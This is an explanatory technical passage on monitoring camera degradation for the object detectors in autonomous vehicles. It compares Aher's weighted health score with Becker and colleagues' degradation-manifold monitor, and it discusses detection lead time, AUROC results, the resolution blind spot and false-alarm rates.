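A fault with a high weight can dominate the score. An obstruction on the lens has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.59. Compression has a weight of 0.76, so the same severity lowers the score only to 0.80. Aher calls a camera healthy from 0.9 upwards, degraded from 0.6 to 0.9 and critical below 0.6. The car could respond to a degraded camera by keeping a greater distance or checking other sensors, and to a critical one by alerting the driver, handing over control or making an emergency manoeuvre. The limits are provisional, and Aher says that each vehicle needs its own.

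To test the monitor, Aher increased the severity of each simulated fault in steps of 0.1 and ran a small YOLOv8 detector on the same images. Aher counted the detector as failing when its mAP had dropped by 20%. It failed under seven of the faults, and in all seven the health score fell below 0.8 at a lower severity than the one at which the detector failed. The gap averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for compression. Neither the detector's average confidence nor three general measures of image quality gave any early warning.

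The monitor also warned under the other five faults, although the detector never reached the failure limit. Some of those warnings may have been right, since a detector could miss many of the smallest objects before its overall mAP fell by 20%. Comparing the warnings with recall at the required object size would show which warnings were right.

One of the five was defocus, where the detector's score tended to rise as the simulated blur increased. This may be because the simulation calculates blur from the reciprocal of each point's estimated depth, which ranges from 0 to 1, and then scales the result so that the most blurred point gets the maximum. Points with a depth near zero have very large reciprocals, so they get far more blur than the rest. With the focus at 0.5 and a correction of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, a point at 0.2 gets only 3% of the maximum. Most objects would then stay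 nearly sharp at any severity.

Loss of resolution isn't among the twelve faults, and the monitor's own input size could prevent it from detecting such a loss. Aher measured the monitor's speed with images of 224 × 224 pixels. If a 1,920-pixel camera switched to 640 pixels, an input of that size would be almost unchanged, while a detector's larger input would lose most of its detail.

A monitor that uses the same input as the detector avoids this mismatch. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built one from the internal features of ordinary detectors with 640-pixel inputs. It is trained to give similar codes to different photographs with the same damage and different codes to photographs with different damage. The distance between a new image's code and the average code of clean images measures how degraded the new image is.

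They scored the monitor by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image looks worse to it than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect monitor 100. These are results for COCO photographs with a mixture of simulated faults:

| Signal | Mildest faults | Middle level | Strongest faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in YOLOv10 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Features of ARNIQA, an image-quality network | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
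| Confidence of a RetinaNet detector | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |

Detector confidence was hardly better than guessing at revealing mild faults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) offers a reason. Designers build and train networks to keep their predictions the same when an image changes in unimportant ways, so those predictions are a poor signal that the image has changed. Retraining a detector on version B could therefore improve its recall but make its confidence even less useful as a warning.

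The monitor was less reliable in real bad weather, where its AUROC ranged from about 64 to 97 depending on the dataset, weather and training. Becker and colleagues stress that the monitor measures how far an image departs from normal conditions and doesn't predict whether the detector will fail.

The monitor's training included images that a program had shrunk and resized, so it covered at least some loss of resolution. But the monitor was also designed to give the same damage the same code at any image scale or resolution, which could make it less likely to detect a small loss. The averages in the table combine many faults, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

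A manufacturer can use the images from the three-version comparison to check whether the monitor raises an alarm early enough. The tester shrinks the images by factors of 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3, enlarges them back to their original size and records how often the monitor raises an alarm at each factor. The alarm has to become reliable before recall for objects of the required size falls below the pass mark. For example, an alarm that starts at a factor of 3 comes too late if the detector already fails at a factor of 2.

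False alarms also limit how useful the monitor is. Becker and colleagues use clean images to choose an alarm level that gives a fixed rate of false alarms, and say that a different camera may need a new level. At 30 images per second, even a 1% rate would flag a clean image about every three seconds. A system that reacts only after most images in the past two seconds have triggered an alarm would avoid many of these interruptions. At 60 km/h, however, the car travels 33 metres in those two seconds, which is more than its stopping distance, so the monitor can protect against a lasting fault but not one that begins just as a child steps into the road.
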